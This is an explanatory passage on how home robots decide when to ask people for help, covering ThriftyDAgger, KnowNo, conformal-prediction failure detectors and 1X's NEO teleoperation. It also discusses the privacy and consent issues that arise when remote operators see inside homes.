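A robot could also ask for help when it is unsure, before anything has gone wrong. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns a task by imitating a person and decides during the task when to hand over control. It asks for help in state $s$ if either

$$N(s) > \delta \quad \text{or} \quad 1-\hat Q(s,a) > \beta,$$

where $N(s)$ measures how much several copies of the robot's policy disagree about what to do, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the task if it takes action $a$. The first test detects novelty and the second detects a likely failure, so a familiar but difficult step can also trigger a request.

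ThriftyDAgger sets the limits $\delta$ and $\beta$ from a budget for human help. If only the most novel 1% and the riskiest 1% of earlier states exceed them, the robot will ask for help in between 1% and 2% of similar states. ThriftyDAgger also uses hysteresis, so the conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for asking for help.

With a person available to help, robots using ThriftyDAgger completed every trial of a simulated task and a real cable-routing task. In a study of ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task, the robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better at their own task. The sample was small, and everyone in it had agreed to supervise. In an unfamiliar kitchen, far more than 2% of states could be novel, so the robot would exceed its budget or have to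 stop asking for help when it needed it most.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for dealing with ambiguous instructions. For example, someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and assigns each a probability, and conformal prediction removes those that are too unlikely. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

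In simulated and real experiments, KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the comparison methods. Its guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble those used for calibration, that the model has an accurate description of the objects in the room, and that the robot can physically perform the chosen action. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the list contains only the plastic one, and the robot won't ask for help.

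Both methods are old by 2026 standards, and researchers have since moved from choosing a plan to detecting failures while the robot acts. Two 2025 papers do this for learned robot policies. *SAFE* trains a failure detector on the internal values of large models that turn images and instructions into movements, using both successful and failed attempts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* uses only successful attempts, which matters at home because nobody wants a robot to fail hundreds of times there to produce training data. Both use conformal prediction to set their alarm limits, so KnowNo's caveat about unfamiliar tasks applies here too.

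*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a general-purpose model that can ask for help. After each step, the model checks the result, then continues, tries again, asks the user or reports. In one example, the software for grasping a cup reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. A separate, faster monitor watches for events such as a person entering the workspace, and can stop the robot under fixed rules without waiting for the model. This separation is sensible because the model may take seconds to reason and could fail to recognize that it needs help. The paper is a research roadmap, so it doesn't show that such a robot asks for help at the right moments in real homes.

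All of these methods need someone to answer. If a robot asks about two bowls when no one is home, it can leave both on the counter. If it has already turned on the hob, it needs a safe action that doesn't depend on a reply.

### A remote operator in the living room

Some makers of home humanoids plan to supply that person themselves. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said owners could schedule a company employee to guide the robot through chores the robot had not yet learned. According to 1X, an operator can connect only with the owner's approval, lights on the robot show when someone is operating it, and owners can mark parts of the home as off limits. The company also said its software could blur people in the video.

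These descriptions come from the company and concern appointments more than emergencies. A scheduled operator can take several minutes to study the room, so the time budget hardly matters. If NEO got into difficulty halfway down a staircase, it would need an operator within seconds or a safe position it could reach alone. The scheduling arrangement isn't evidence that 1X can provide either.

There is little independent evidence. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO shortly before the launch, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every task she saw it perform. Putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. This was one journalist's test of an early machine, and later software may do much better, but at that point the operator was doing the work rather than standing by for rare exits from the operational design domain.

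Routine help is expensive, so companies have a reason to reduce it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, caution that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished. Fewer operator sessions could therefore mean that the robot has improved or that the company has raised the threshold at which the robot requests help.

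Remote help also raises a consent problem that is rare on a motorway. The owner can approve a session, but a visiting friend, a cleaner or a child has not agreed to let a stranger look around the room. Software can blur people in the video only when it detects them. If it works on 99% of frames, ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second still shows someone recognisably in about 180 frames. Blurring can also make the operator's job harder, because someone steering a robot past a toddler needs to see where the child's hands are.

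In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that intimate images from test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners, including one of a woman on the toilet, had appeared on social media after contract workers received them for labelling. iRobot said that the machines were development models and that their users had agreed to share data. Those workers only saw recordings, whereas the operator of a humanoid sees the home live and can move the robot around in it.
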